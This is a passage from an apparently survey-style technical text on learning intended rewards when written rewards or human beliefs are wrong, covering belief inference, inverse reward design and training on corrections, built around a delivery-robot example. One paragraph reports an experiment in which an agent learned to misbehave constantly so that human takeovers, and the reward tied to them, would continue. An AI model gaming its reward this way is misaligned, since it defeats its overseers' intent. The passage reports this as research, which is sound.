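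The trial probably overstates how strongly beliefs distort feedback in ordinary use. Its instructions were blunt, while real misconceptions are often subtle. Participants also never saw Elfie carry out a plan, which might have corrected their beliefs. They were mostly undergraduates, with an average age of 20, and 97% had ties to one university.

People's beliefs about the agent's abilities also shape the preferences they give, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which Shaheen and colleagues describe as the closest earlier study. For example, a designer might prefer the corridor only because they think the delivery robot is too clumsy for the shortcut. A robot that took this preference at face value would learn that the designer dislikes the shortcut itself.

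### Inferring beliefs when the reward is known

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer beliefs by watching people carry out tasks with known rewards. If someone who wants to reach a target below them keeps pressing "left", they probably think that "left" moves them down. The method applies noisily rational choice, with β = 1, to the Q-values of single actions. These Q-values follow from the person's beliefs and not from the real environment:

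Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the person gives to ending up in s′, and V(s) is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in s. The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for the T that best explains the person's actions:

1. Record the person's actions on several tasks, each with a known reward.
2. Start with a guess at T, shared by all the tasks, and a separate Q-function for each task.
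3. Score the guess by how improbable it makes the recorded actions, and add a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation for Q disagree.
4. Adjust T and the Q-functions to lower the score, and repeat.

The penalty ties the Q-functions to T. Without it, they could fit the person's actions without providing any information about the person's beliefs. The method needs several tasks because the actions in a single task can be explained trivially, by assuming the person believes that every action leads straight to the target.

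Suppose we know that the delivery designer's reward is the written one, and they steer the robot five times, taking the corridor each time. At β = 1, someone who knew that the shortcut was open would take the corridor 12% of the time. Someone who thought it was locked would expect a return of 6 from the corridor and 5 from trying the door, which wastes a step, so they would take the corridor 73% of the time. Five corridor trips therefore favour the locked-door belief by about 8,700 to one.

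But the delivery reward is itself in doubt. A designer who knows that the shortcut is open and has an unstated wet-floor penalty of 10 would take the corridor over 99.9% of the time, so the same trips would no longer be evidence of a false belief. An engineer would need practice tasks in which the designer has no unstated wishes, such as a game with an announced score. The designer would also have to plan without seeing the results, because Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay fixed, and seeing the open door would change the designer's belief about the shortcut.

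Reddy and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a 7×7 grid in which any cell could be the target, and gave the simulated users scrambled controls. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, though they were harder to learn when the scrambling differed from cell to cell. A standard reward-learning method recovered accurate rewards from the users' misguided behaviour when it used the inferred beliefs, and failed when it assumed that users understood the controls.

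Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The physics that best explained their play ran more slowly than the real game, as if they underestimated the forces involved. To assist the players, a program used these inferred physics to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players landed more often and crashed less often with this help. However, the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player, whatever they believe about the physics. No one could check the inferred beliefs against the players' real ones.

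The beliefs in this study were also very simple. Game speed mattered far more than the other six physical settings. The models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, far fewer than the full set of transition probabilities that expectation alignment requires.

### Inferring beliefs and reward together

When no task has a known reward, a method has to infer the beliefs and the reward at once. Reddy and colleagues report that this is usually too difficult for their own algorithm. In their grid world, an adapted version of an earlier method for joint inference did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

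Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, had more success with ratings. The robot generates random behaviours, and a person rates each one. The method assumes that people work out what they would expect the robot to do, given their beliefs and their reward, and rate each behaviour by how well it matches. In their formula, the average rating for a behaviour of n steps is

highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n),

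where π(a | s) is the probability that the person expects action a in state s. If a person expects the two actions of a short behaviour with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.6 of the highest rating, or 3 out of 5. The method starts with prior distributions over the reward weights and the believed transitions. It then draws samples of both, compares the ratings they predict with the real ones, and shifts the distributions towards the samples that predict well. The result is an approximate posterior over rewards and beliefs. Besides the ratings, the method needs the real transitions, a list of features that the reward may depend on, and the priors.

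Ratings can distinguish between explanations that the designer's own trips cannot. Suppose the delivery robot enters the shortcut, and consider only the rating for that step. A designer who thinks the door is locked would expect this step 27% of the time and rate it 1.3 out of 5. A designer who knows the door is open and has a wet-floor penalty of 10 would almost never expect it and would rate it close to 0. This depends on people rating by the formula, though, and a designer who watched the robot go through the door would probably stop believing it was locked.

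Gong and Zhang simulated people in a 7×7 grid who confused up with down or had all four directions wrong. In both cases, the error in the reward their method learned was about 12, compared with 16 to 18 for a joint method they adapted and 23 to 28 for two methods that assumed correct beliefs. When the simulated people confused up with down, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true reward.

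They also ran a small online study of a robot that fetches coffee in the rain and may spill the coffee if it holds an umbrella. After exclusions, 12 people rated a humanoid robot and 12 rated a wheeled one. The humanoid group thought their robot more likely to spill the coffee, although Gong and Zhang had made it less likely to, and they cared more about keeping the robot dry. The method recovered both differences, while a version that assumed correct beliefs wrongly inferred that the wheeled group cared more. This is encouraging, but the study only checked which group scored higher on two questions, and it does not show that the method can recover one person's model of a whole environment.

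### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can determine what a person wants unless one assumes something about how the person reasons. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). Two opposite accounts of the delivery designer fit the same behaviour:

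- The designer dislikes the wet floor and picks the best route, so they take the corridor.
- The designer likes the wet floor and picks the worst route, so they take the corridor.

Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy, so further observation would not help. Every reward function fits every policy if the planner is free to vary.

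When two theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Flipping the sign of both adds very little to the program, so simplicity cannot rule out the perverse account. Some of the simplest accounts are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. A realistic account would have to include the many details of human bias, and they argue, without a formal proof, that this makes it longer.

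A learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about people's wants or rationality that observation cannot supply. Reddy and colleagues assume that people plan nearly optimally given their beliefs and that the rewards of some tasks are known. Gong and Zhang assume a particular way of planning and rating, along with the priors. They reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that the impossibility result applies only when the person's reasoning process is unknown, though they accept that some ambiguity remains.

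Even with the planner fixed, the remaining ambiguity can be as bad as the original one if the human's beliefs are free to vary. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet with a hand that only an unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the cards. Alice reasons well in both cases, but the same call fits exactly opposite rewards because her beliefs differ.

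Looking at how Alice reached her decision would settle the question. Asking her would too, if she answers honestly, and honesty is an easier assumption to defend than most of those above. For the delivery robot, one question about whether the shortcut is locked could replace a lot of inference.

Another option is to learn people's typical errors from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this with demonstrations from many similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that the 2019 paper found such learning difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

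### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

Every assumption about people will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error can affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) studied this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for methods that infer a reward from a person's policy. They found that the noisily rational model of choice tolerates some errors. For example, a learner with the wrong rationality parameter β can still rank all policies correctly, given enough data. But if the learner is wrong about the transitions or discount factor the person assumes, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies.

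That result concerned exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct model to give a nearly correct reward. Two years later, they proved otherwise in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Even a tiny error in the transitions or the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee that the learned reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same weakness for all three standard models of how people choose: perfect optimality, noisily rational choice and a variant that rewards randomness.

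Suppose an action leads to either a dry spot or a wet spot, and a person thinks the two are equally likely. If they value the dry spot at +1,000 and the wet one at −1,000, the values cancel out, and they behave as if both were zero. But if the real chances are 51% dry and 49% wet, the action is worth +20 on average, twice the reward for a delivery. A learner that assumes the person knows the real chances might infer from their indifference that neither spot matters.

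Few people have rewards like these, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such cases might avoid the problem. It is difficult to do this without also excluding the person's actual reward.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, though they too prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes, and the learner can still infer a badly wrong reward. But their proof relies on the person departing from the learner's model at precisely the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person's behaviour. The condition means roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes a person switch away from it, and it fails in a simple navigation task they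 describe.

For false beliefs about transitions, they limit the error in the behavioural model to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest error in the believed transitions).

With four actions, rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.99, the factor on the last term is 800,000. An error of only 0.01 in the transitions then gives an upper limit of 8,000, which is more than the error could ever be in such a task. The formula shows that accuracy eventually helps, but it guarantees nothing useful in practice.

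Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed model approached the simulated person's behaviour. The same happened with a policy trained to imitate ten real players. However, each experiment inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. This objection is sound in general but matters less for a parameter like the landing pad's position. Together, the results suggest that a learner with few candidate rewards can tolerate a slightly wrong model of the person.

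A mistake about whether the designer thinks a door is locked can greatly distort what the robot infers, though. Suppose the delivery robot considers only two wet-floor penalties, 0 and 10, and wrongly assumes that the designer knows the shortcut is open. If the designer doesn't mind the wet floor but takes the corridor five times because they believe the shortcut is locked, the robot would favour the penalty of 10 by more than 40,000 to one. The robot is wrong about only one of the designer's beliefs, but the choice of route depends on that belief.

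### Correcting the belief instead

An engineer could instead tell the designer that the shortcut is open. The designer could then add a wet-floor penalty or decide that crossing is fine, and the robot would not need a model of the false belief. Explanation would help even in Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, where a person confuses the switches. Once that person learned which switch was which, they could write an ordinary reward for pressing the right one.

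The Elfie trial gives some evidence that this can work, since a few lines of text changed the perceived risk by about one standard deviation, even when the pictures suggested otherwise. But the participants had no experience of Elfie's world and little reason to doubt what they read. Shaheen and colleagues cite research on risk suggesting that beliefs often resist contrary evidence, and they note that a cautious person may never let an agent try the action that would prove them wrong. The direct effects in their trial also suggest that people may change their feedback after an explanation without changing their beliefs.

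Gong and Zhang say the simplest response to a biased belief is to inform the person, but they did not test this. They also mention having robots behave as people expect whenever feasible, which avoids surprises but may mean passing up better options.

Explanation also requires someone to find the belief that needs correcting. This is easy in a building with two routes, where the engineer can show the designer a complete map. In a large environment, nobody can explain everything, so the robot must choose which facts to explain. It can do part of this without knowing what the designer believes, by pointing out the facts its plan depends on, such as the open door. For small environments with a designer at hand, explaining or asking seems a better first step than inferring beliefs from behaviour, because it needs far less data and fewer assumptions about how people plan. Neither is possible once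 the designer has left, when the robot has only the reward and whatever it can find out about the circumstances in which the designer wrote it.

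## Using the environment for which the reward was written

A reward may work well in the place where its designer tested it. Suppose the shortcut really was locked when the delivery designer wrote the reward, and someone unlocked it a year later. The designer had no false beliefs, and the robot behaved well as long as the door stayed locked. If the robot has a record of the old building, it can work out which parts of the reward mattered there and which nobody tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method that needs no further contact with the designer.

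### The written reward as evidence

The method starts from the reward design problem, which has four parts: the intended reward, the design environment (an MDP without its reward), the set of rewards the designer could have written, and a model of how the agent will behave under each of them. The designer tries to pick the written reward that makes the agent earn the most intended reward in the design environment. In inverse reward design, the robot knows the written reward and every part of the problem except the intended reward, and computes a posterior over the intended reward.

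The central assumption is that designers are more likely to write a reward that makes the agent behave better *in the design environment*, as judged by the intended reward. This implies nothing about how well the written reward works in other environments.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat each reward as a weighted sum of features. The delivery reward has a weight of 10 for delivering the parcel, −1 for each step and 0 for crossing the wet floor. Let φ(w̃) be the average feature totals when an agent follows written weights w̃ in the design environment, so that w·φ(w̃) is the return of that behaviour if the intended weights are w. The probability of writing w̃ is then

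P(w̃ | w) = exp(β × w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_w′ exp(β × w·φ(w′)).

This is noisily rational choice, with written rewards as the options. Multiplying by the prior probability of w and rescaling gives the posterior.

The normalising term Z(w) is the difficult part because it sums over every reward w′ that the designer could have written. There may be infinitely many, and finding out how the agent would behave under each one requires solving a planning problem. The term also differs between candidates w, so it doesn't cancel out.

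Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of written rewards, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up the results. The sum also includes the best behaviour for the candidate w itself, although the printed formula omits the exponential from this term, apparently by mistake. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over all possible trajectories. This in effect assumes that the designer demonstrated the behaviour β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations.

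### The delivery robot and the unlocked door

Suppose the robot considers three possible weights for crossing the wet floor, −5, 0 and +5, and initially gives each a probability of one third. A crossing counts once per trip, however long it takes. In the old building, the written reward sends the robot down the corridor, which returns 6 under all three weights. Because the door was locked, any other reward the designer might have written would also have kept the robot off the wet floor, so Z is the same for all three weights. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about the wet floor, and each weight keeps its probability of one third.

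If the shortcut had been open in the design environment, the same written reward would have been informative, because it would have sent the robot across the wet floor and a designer who disliked this would probably have written something else. With β = 1 and only these three weights to choose from, the probability of −5 would fall from 33% to about 4%.

The robot now has to choose a route in the new building.

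| Route | Weight −5 | Weight 0 | Weight +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 3 |

A robot that maximises its return averaged over the candidate rewards takes the shortcut, as it would if it trusted the written reward, because averaging over rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the corridor. The robot makes this choice only if the prior includes a sufficiently negative weight. If the lowest candidate were −1, the shortcut's worst case would be 7, and the robot would take the shortcut.

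Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In the table, zero is the return for doing nothing. If the robot measured each route against the shortcut, the shortcut would score 0 under every weight, while the corridor would score 3, −2 and −7. The corridor's worst case would be −7, so the robot would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the agent's average behaviour in the design environment worked best. For the delivery robot, that behaviour is the corridor trip, so the robot leaves its old route only if the new one is better under every candidate weight.

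The posterior would be the same even if the designer had remembered the wet floor and written a penalty of 10, because the penalty would have made no difference behind a locked door. The method uses only the behaviour that a reward produces in the design environment, so it ignores a weight that the designer wrote on purpose. A designer who writes a penalty probably means it, and the prior could easily reflect this.

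### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot drives to a target over dirt and grass. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. They compared the share of runs in which the robot touched lava when it used inverse reward design and when it took the written reward literally.

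In the first of four versions, the robot could recognise every terrain, including lava, but the design map contained no lava. In the second, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed on the design map. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava.

The other two versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains predicted this reward directly from the 50 numbers. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

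Inverse reward design made the robot avoid lava in the first two versions and in the regression version. Both robots did considerably worse with the classifier, which was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Planning for the worst case separately at each step was much more reliable than planning for a single worst case over the whole trip, because the robot had a limited sample of rewards and a single sampled reward rarely captured the worst case for every kind of cell.

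These results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but the test was favourable. All the unfamiliar terrain was lava, so a robot that refused to enter unfamiliar terrain would also have done well in the first version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning method by comparing options on the first two versions, which probably inflates the results on those versions. No person wrote any of the rewards, so the experiments did not test whether the formula describes how real designers behave.

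### Getting more from the designer

If the designer is still available, the robot can ask questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never picked one. Standard inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks Alice to choose between two rewards that would each pick a worse flight, one a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals how she feels about overnight flights. The robot picks each question to maximise expected information gain.

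In simulations with a million candidate rewards, such questions led to better choices in new environments than standard inverse reward design. Even randomly chosen questions did so after about five answers. But the simulated designer answered according to the exact formula and β that the robot assumed. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the design environment. The delivery robot could not learn about the wet floor from any number of questions about the locked building, because every reward leads to a trip that avoids the wet floor.

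*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this problem by changing the environment. The robot searches a large set of possible environments for the one in which a new reward from the designer would be most informative. For the delivery robot, that could be a building with the shortcut open, where the designer would see the robot cross the wet floor and would then add a penalty for it. Fourteen robotics experts used the method over four rounds to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The resulting cars had fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than cars whose rewards the experts designed using random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road with two other cars. The set of environments still has to include the situations the robot will meet later, so someone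 must think to include a building with the shortcut open.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. Each reward only has to work in its own environment, and the robot multiplies the likelihoods to get a single posterior. Suppose the delivery designer writes the original reward for the locked building and a reward with a wet-floor weight of −5 for a second building, where the shortcut is open. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability that the true weight is −5 rises to about 93%. The average return of the shortcut falls to 3.3, so the robot takes the corridor without special caution.

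Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 participants who designed rewards for grid worlds and 60 who designed them for a robot arm. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward to suit them all, and lost 69.8% less return in new environments. In follow-up studies with a wider range of tasks, the reductions were 25.7% and 43.6%. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five present, each separate reward was as hard to write as a joint one, and with only two, both approaches were easy. Participants had to reproduce a route shown on the screen, so the studies measured how well people can tune weights, not how well they can remember everything they care about.

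Different people may also write conflicting rewards for the same task. Multiplying likelihoods then works badly, because every candidate looks improbable given one reward or the other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, instead simulate a mixture of trips, some following each reward, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution over rewards. They prove that optimising any reward in this distribution yields at least as much intended reward as optimising the worse of the two written rewards.

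That guarantee holds only in the environment of the simulated trips. In the locked building, a reward with a wet-floor penalty of 10 and one with no penalty produce identical trips, so the method would discard a disagreement that matters once the door opens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that in a new environment the distribution has to contain the intended reward itself, not just one that produced the same behaviour before. One of their variants also includes rewards that take some weights from each source. This makes the distribution more likely to contain the intended reward, but it gives the robot less guidance. In a toy kitchen, one reward favoured cake, the other favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With the basic method, the robot made dough, which is useful for cake and toast, while with the variant it left the flour alone in case the human wanted pasta.

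*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case planning but replaces the design environment with an assumption about how strongly the written and intended rewards correlate. This removes the need for a record of the old building, but if the features are poorly chosen, there can be almost no correlation, and the resulting policy will probably perform badly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps a region of possible weights and narrows it by asking the designer for preferences. *GIFT* (2026) aims to adapt rewards that a robot has learned from people in one setting to another setting, without retraining, by grounding them in what those people were trying to achieve.

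### Whether one reward can suit both environments

Inverse reward design assumes that a single intended reward is right in both the old and new environments, as He and Dragan state explicitly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also assumes that there is a true reward over outcomes, that the agent does not know this reward, and that the written reward depends on it and not on the agent's actual environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan reject a single intended reward because they prove that sometimes no reward suits both the human's model and the real environment. They conclude that this "rules out the possibility of using methods like inverse reward design".

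Their proof uses the example of the two confused switches, but the example fails if the human can reward arriving in the safe state. They might reply that each reward belongs to a state and an action, and that the agent cannot act in the end states, but they also count visits to a state by adding up the actions taken there. The safe state therefore has a visit frequency of zero, and the human's expectation of reaching it fails even in the human's own model. Adding a "wait" action to the end states would fix the count, but the human could then reward waiting in the safe state, and that reward would suit both models. In their experiments, they attached rewards to states alone, which also lets the human reward the safe state.

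A shared reward always exists when the human wants the agent to reach one goal state and avoid certain others, provided that there are finitely many states and the agent can do this in both models. The reward is 1 for each step spent in the goal state, a very large penalty for each forbidden state, and 0 elsewhere. If the penalty is large enough, no optimal policy risks entering a forbidden state, and any policy that reaches the goal beats one that doesn't. All the expectation sets in Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments were of this kind.

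The theorem is still true, but it needs a different example. Suppose a guard robot has to choose between two rooms unpredictably, so that each has some chance of a visit. It has two buttons. The human thinks the left one sends it to room A or room B at random and the right one always sends it to A. In reality, the right button picks a room at random and the left one always sends it to B. Let L and R be the rewards for pressing the buttons, and a and b the values of ending up in each room. A shared reward would have to satisfy

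- in the human's model, L + (a + b)/2 > R + a;
- in reality, R + (a + b)/2 > L + b.

Adding the two inequalities gives L + R + a + b > L + R + a + b, which is impossible. So no reward on states and actions can work in both models, although the robot could meet the human's expectations in either.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues earlier proved a similar result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies, rather than by which states the agent visits. Some of these tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that suits them all. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a shared reward for a finite set of environments if one exists.

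Mechergui and Sreedharan are right that inverse reward design cannot be a universal solution, but the theorem does not rule it out for ordinary tasks such as the delivery. Worst-case planning can sometimes succeed even without a shared reward. Suppose the guard robot's posterior contained one reward that gives 1 for room A and 0 for room B, and another that gives the reverse. Choosing at random would be worth ½ under both rewards, while always going to B would be worth 0 under the first. The robot would therefore press the random button, as the human wants.

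More practically, the robot may be unable to identify a shared reward even when one exists. If the robot treats the human's confused model of the switches as the design environment, two rewards explain the written reward equally well, one for pressing the switch that the human thinks is safe and one for reaching safety. In reality these rewards favour opposite switches, and both switches have the same worst case, so the robot has to ask.

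### What the method requires

The robot needs an accurate record of the design environment. This is often easier to get than an account of someone's beliefs, since a company may still have the simulator or floor plan that its engineers used. But an error in the record can be just as harmful. If the record wrongly showed the shortcut as open, the robot would conclude that the designer had probably accepted the wet floor, and might ignore the possibility of a penalty.

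Some combination of the robot's features also has to approximate the intended reward, though the robot doesn't need a detector for every hazard, as the regression version of Lavaland showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of these values is unlikely to match what the designer wants, and the method can't recover a reward that its prior excludes.

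The behaviour in the design environment must also be nearly optimal. This is plausible when the designer has watched the agent there and corrected the reward until it worked. But more than half of the practitioners in the study by Booth and colleagues failed to write such a reward even for a small grid world. Inverse reward design would treat their mistakes as evidence of what they wanted, because it models errors as random noise rather than systematic misjudgements.

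Finally, worst-case planning assumes the worst about every untested feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. If the corridor were blocked and the candidate weights ranged down to −10, the shortcut's worst case would be −2, and a robot that could wait without penalty would stay at the dock with the parcel. In a building with many new features, it might hardly move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer, because it cannot learn from caution alone whether the floor is safe to cross.

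## Training on corrective actions together with the written reward

A designer who can watch the robot can simply point out that it should have taken the corridor, without explaining their beliefs or answering questions about the wet floor. Jiang and colleagues built a learning algorithm, ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards), that uses such corrections. The agent keeps training on the written reward, and the corrections are meant to override that reward where it leads the agent to the wrong action.

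Jiang and colleagues train on both corrective actions and the written reward because each has a weakness. The written reward scores every step but may be wrong, while a person can correct only a small share of the steps and may also be wrong. The researchers expect the two kinds of error to occur mostly in different situations, so that each source makes up for the other's errors.

### The three phases

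ICoPro trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function. It repeats three phases, for 150 rounds in the highway experiments and 100 to 400 rounds in the Atari ones.

In the first phase, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, usually 5,000 in an Atari game, and nearly always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. A person then corrects or skips short segments of this behaviour, each 25 steps long in Atari games and 10 in highway driving.

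In the second phase, the network trains only on the corrections, including those from earlier rounds. It minimises the margin loss, which for a state s where the person named the action a_L is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_L, a)] − Q(s, a_L).

The term l(a_L, a) is zero for the named action and a fixed margin C for every other action. The loss is therefore zero only when the named action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least C, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.05. The phase ends when the network's highest-valued action matches the person's in 98% of the corrected states.

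In the third phase, the network trains on the sum of four losses:

- The one-step reward loss is the square of Q(s, a) − [r + γ × max Q̄(s′, a′)], where r is the written reward for the step and s′ is the next state. Q̄ is the target network, a copy of the network that stays fixed for a while so that the training has a stable target.
- The n-step reward loss does the same with the rewards of the next n steps, usually 20.
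- The margin loss on the person's corrections, with a weight of 0.5, keeps the network from forgetting them.
- The margin loss on pseudo-labels, also with a weight of 0.5, covers states that nobody has corrected. It treats the target network's preferred action as if a person had named it.

The reward losses also carry the effect of a correction back to earlier states. The one-step loss moves a change in value back only one state per target-network update, and ICoPro makes only one or two of these updates per round. The n-step loss can move the change back 20 states at once. Jiang and colleagues concede that the n-step loss lacks a theoretical justification for learning the best policy, because its rewards come from the actions the agent happened to take at the time.

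Pseudo-labels slow the network's drift away from what it learned in the second phase, without requiring human effort. But they also reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the building has a second dock with its own wet-floor shortcut. If the network has generalised the correction from the first dock, a pseudo-label at the second helps to preserve it. If not, the pseudo-label is the shortcut, which makes the wrong action harder to unlearn until someone corrects it there too.

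In a preliminary experiment for *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) turned corrections into rewards by giving the agent +1 whenever a human took over. The agent learned to misbehave all the time so that the human would stay in control and the rewards would continue. Their method, PVP, instead sets the Q-value of the human's action to +1 and that of the overridden action to −1, then spreads these values to other states without using any reward.

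### How a correction competes with the reward

At the dock, the delivery robot's Q-values are 8 for the shortcut and 6 for the corridor. The designer corrects it to the corridor. With a margin of 1, which is easier to follow than 0.05, the loss is

max(8 + 1, 6 + 0) − 6 = 9 − 6 = 3.

Training on this loss lowers the shortcut's value and raises the corridor's. If the network could change each value separately, the two values would move by equal amounts until the loss reached zero. The shortcut would then be at 6.5 and the corridor at 7.5, so the robot would take the corridor.

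The reward losses then pull the values back. Entering the shortcut costs 1 and leads to the wet floor, from which the remaining return is 9, so the target for the shortcut is still 8. The target for the corridor is still 6. The outcome depends on how much weight the margin loss has compared with the reward losses. If that relative weight is w, the training minimises

(Q_shortcut − 8)² + (Q_corridor − 6)² + w × max(0, Q_shortcut + 1 − Q_corridor).

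| w | Shortcut | Corridor | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 3 or more | 6.5 | 7.5 | Corridor |

The correction overrides the written reward when w is greater than 2, the amount by which the written reward favours the shortcut. The margin loss has a gradient of the same size however far apart the values are, while the gradient of a squared error grows as a value moves farther from its target. A correction is therefore least effective where the written reward favours the wrong action most strongly. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the optimal route, but w would then have to exceed 20. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the reward for a single step was always between −1 and 1, which helped keep such gaps small.

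The relative weight w depends on how often corrections are sampled as well as on the weight of 0.5 in the formula. ICoPro trains on equal-sized batches of corrections and ordinary steps, although it has far fewer corrections. By the end of the highway experiments, it had 1,500 corrections and drew its ordinary steps from the latest 100,000, so each correction was sampled about 67 times as often as each ordinary step.

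In a task as short as the delivery, this might still not be enough. Suppose the robot has recently taken each route on half its trips and every correction concerns the dock. The two routes have six steps in total, so each route's first step makes up a sixth of the data. With two reward losses and a weight of 0.5, w is 0.5 / (2 × 1/6) = 1.5, and the robot goes back to the shortcut. If every trip also included seven steps elsewhere in the building, each first step would make up a twentieth of the data, w would be 5, and the robot would keep following the correction. This is the balance that long training would reach, but ICoPro's third phase makes only one or two passes through the data before the next round begins.

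### When the reward and the correction disagree

ICoPro takes the margin loss from research on learning from demonstrations. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) used it in DQfD, a method that trains first on recordings of a human player and then on the game's own reward as well. They found that DQfD needed both the margin loss and the reward losses. Without the margin loss, nothing gives realistic values to actions that the player never tried, and the network may learn from whichever of these values is highest. The reward losses are needed to connect the values of one state to those of the next.

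DQfD and most later work on imperfect demonstrations assume that the reward is right, which affects what counts as a good result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested DQfD in a small grid world with a short and a long path to the goal, and gave it demonstrations of the long one. DQfD never switched to the short path, while their own method, which has no imitation loss, did. They count this against DQfD, but the delivery designer, whose written reward is wrong, wants a robot that sticks to the longer route.

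Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, also object that the margin loss can prevent the agent from improving on the demonstrator. Their agent imitates a human action only if its own Q-function rates that action above the one it would have chosen. This filter removes bad advice when the reward is right, but a wrong reward makes it discard the advice the agent needs most. At the dock, for example, the corridor is worth 6 and the shortcut 8, so the filter would discard the designer's correction.

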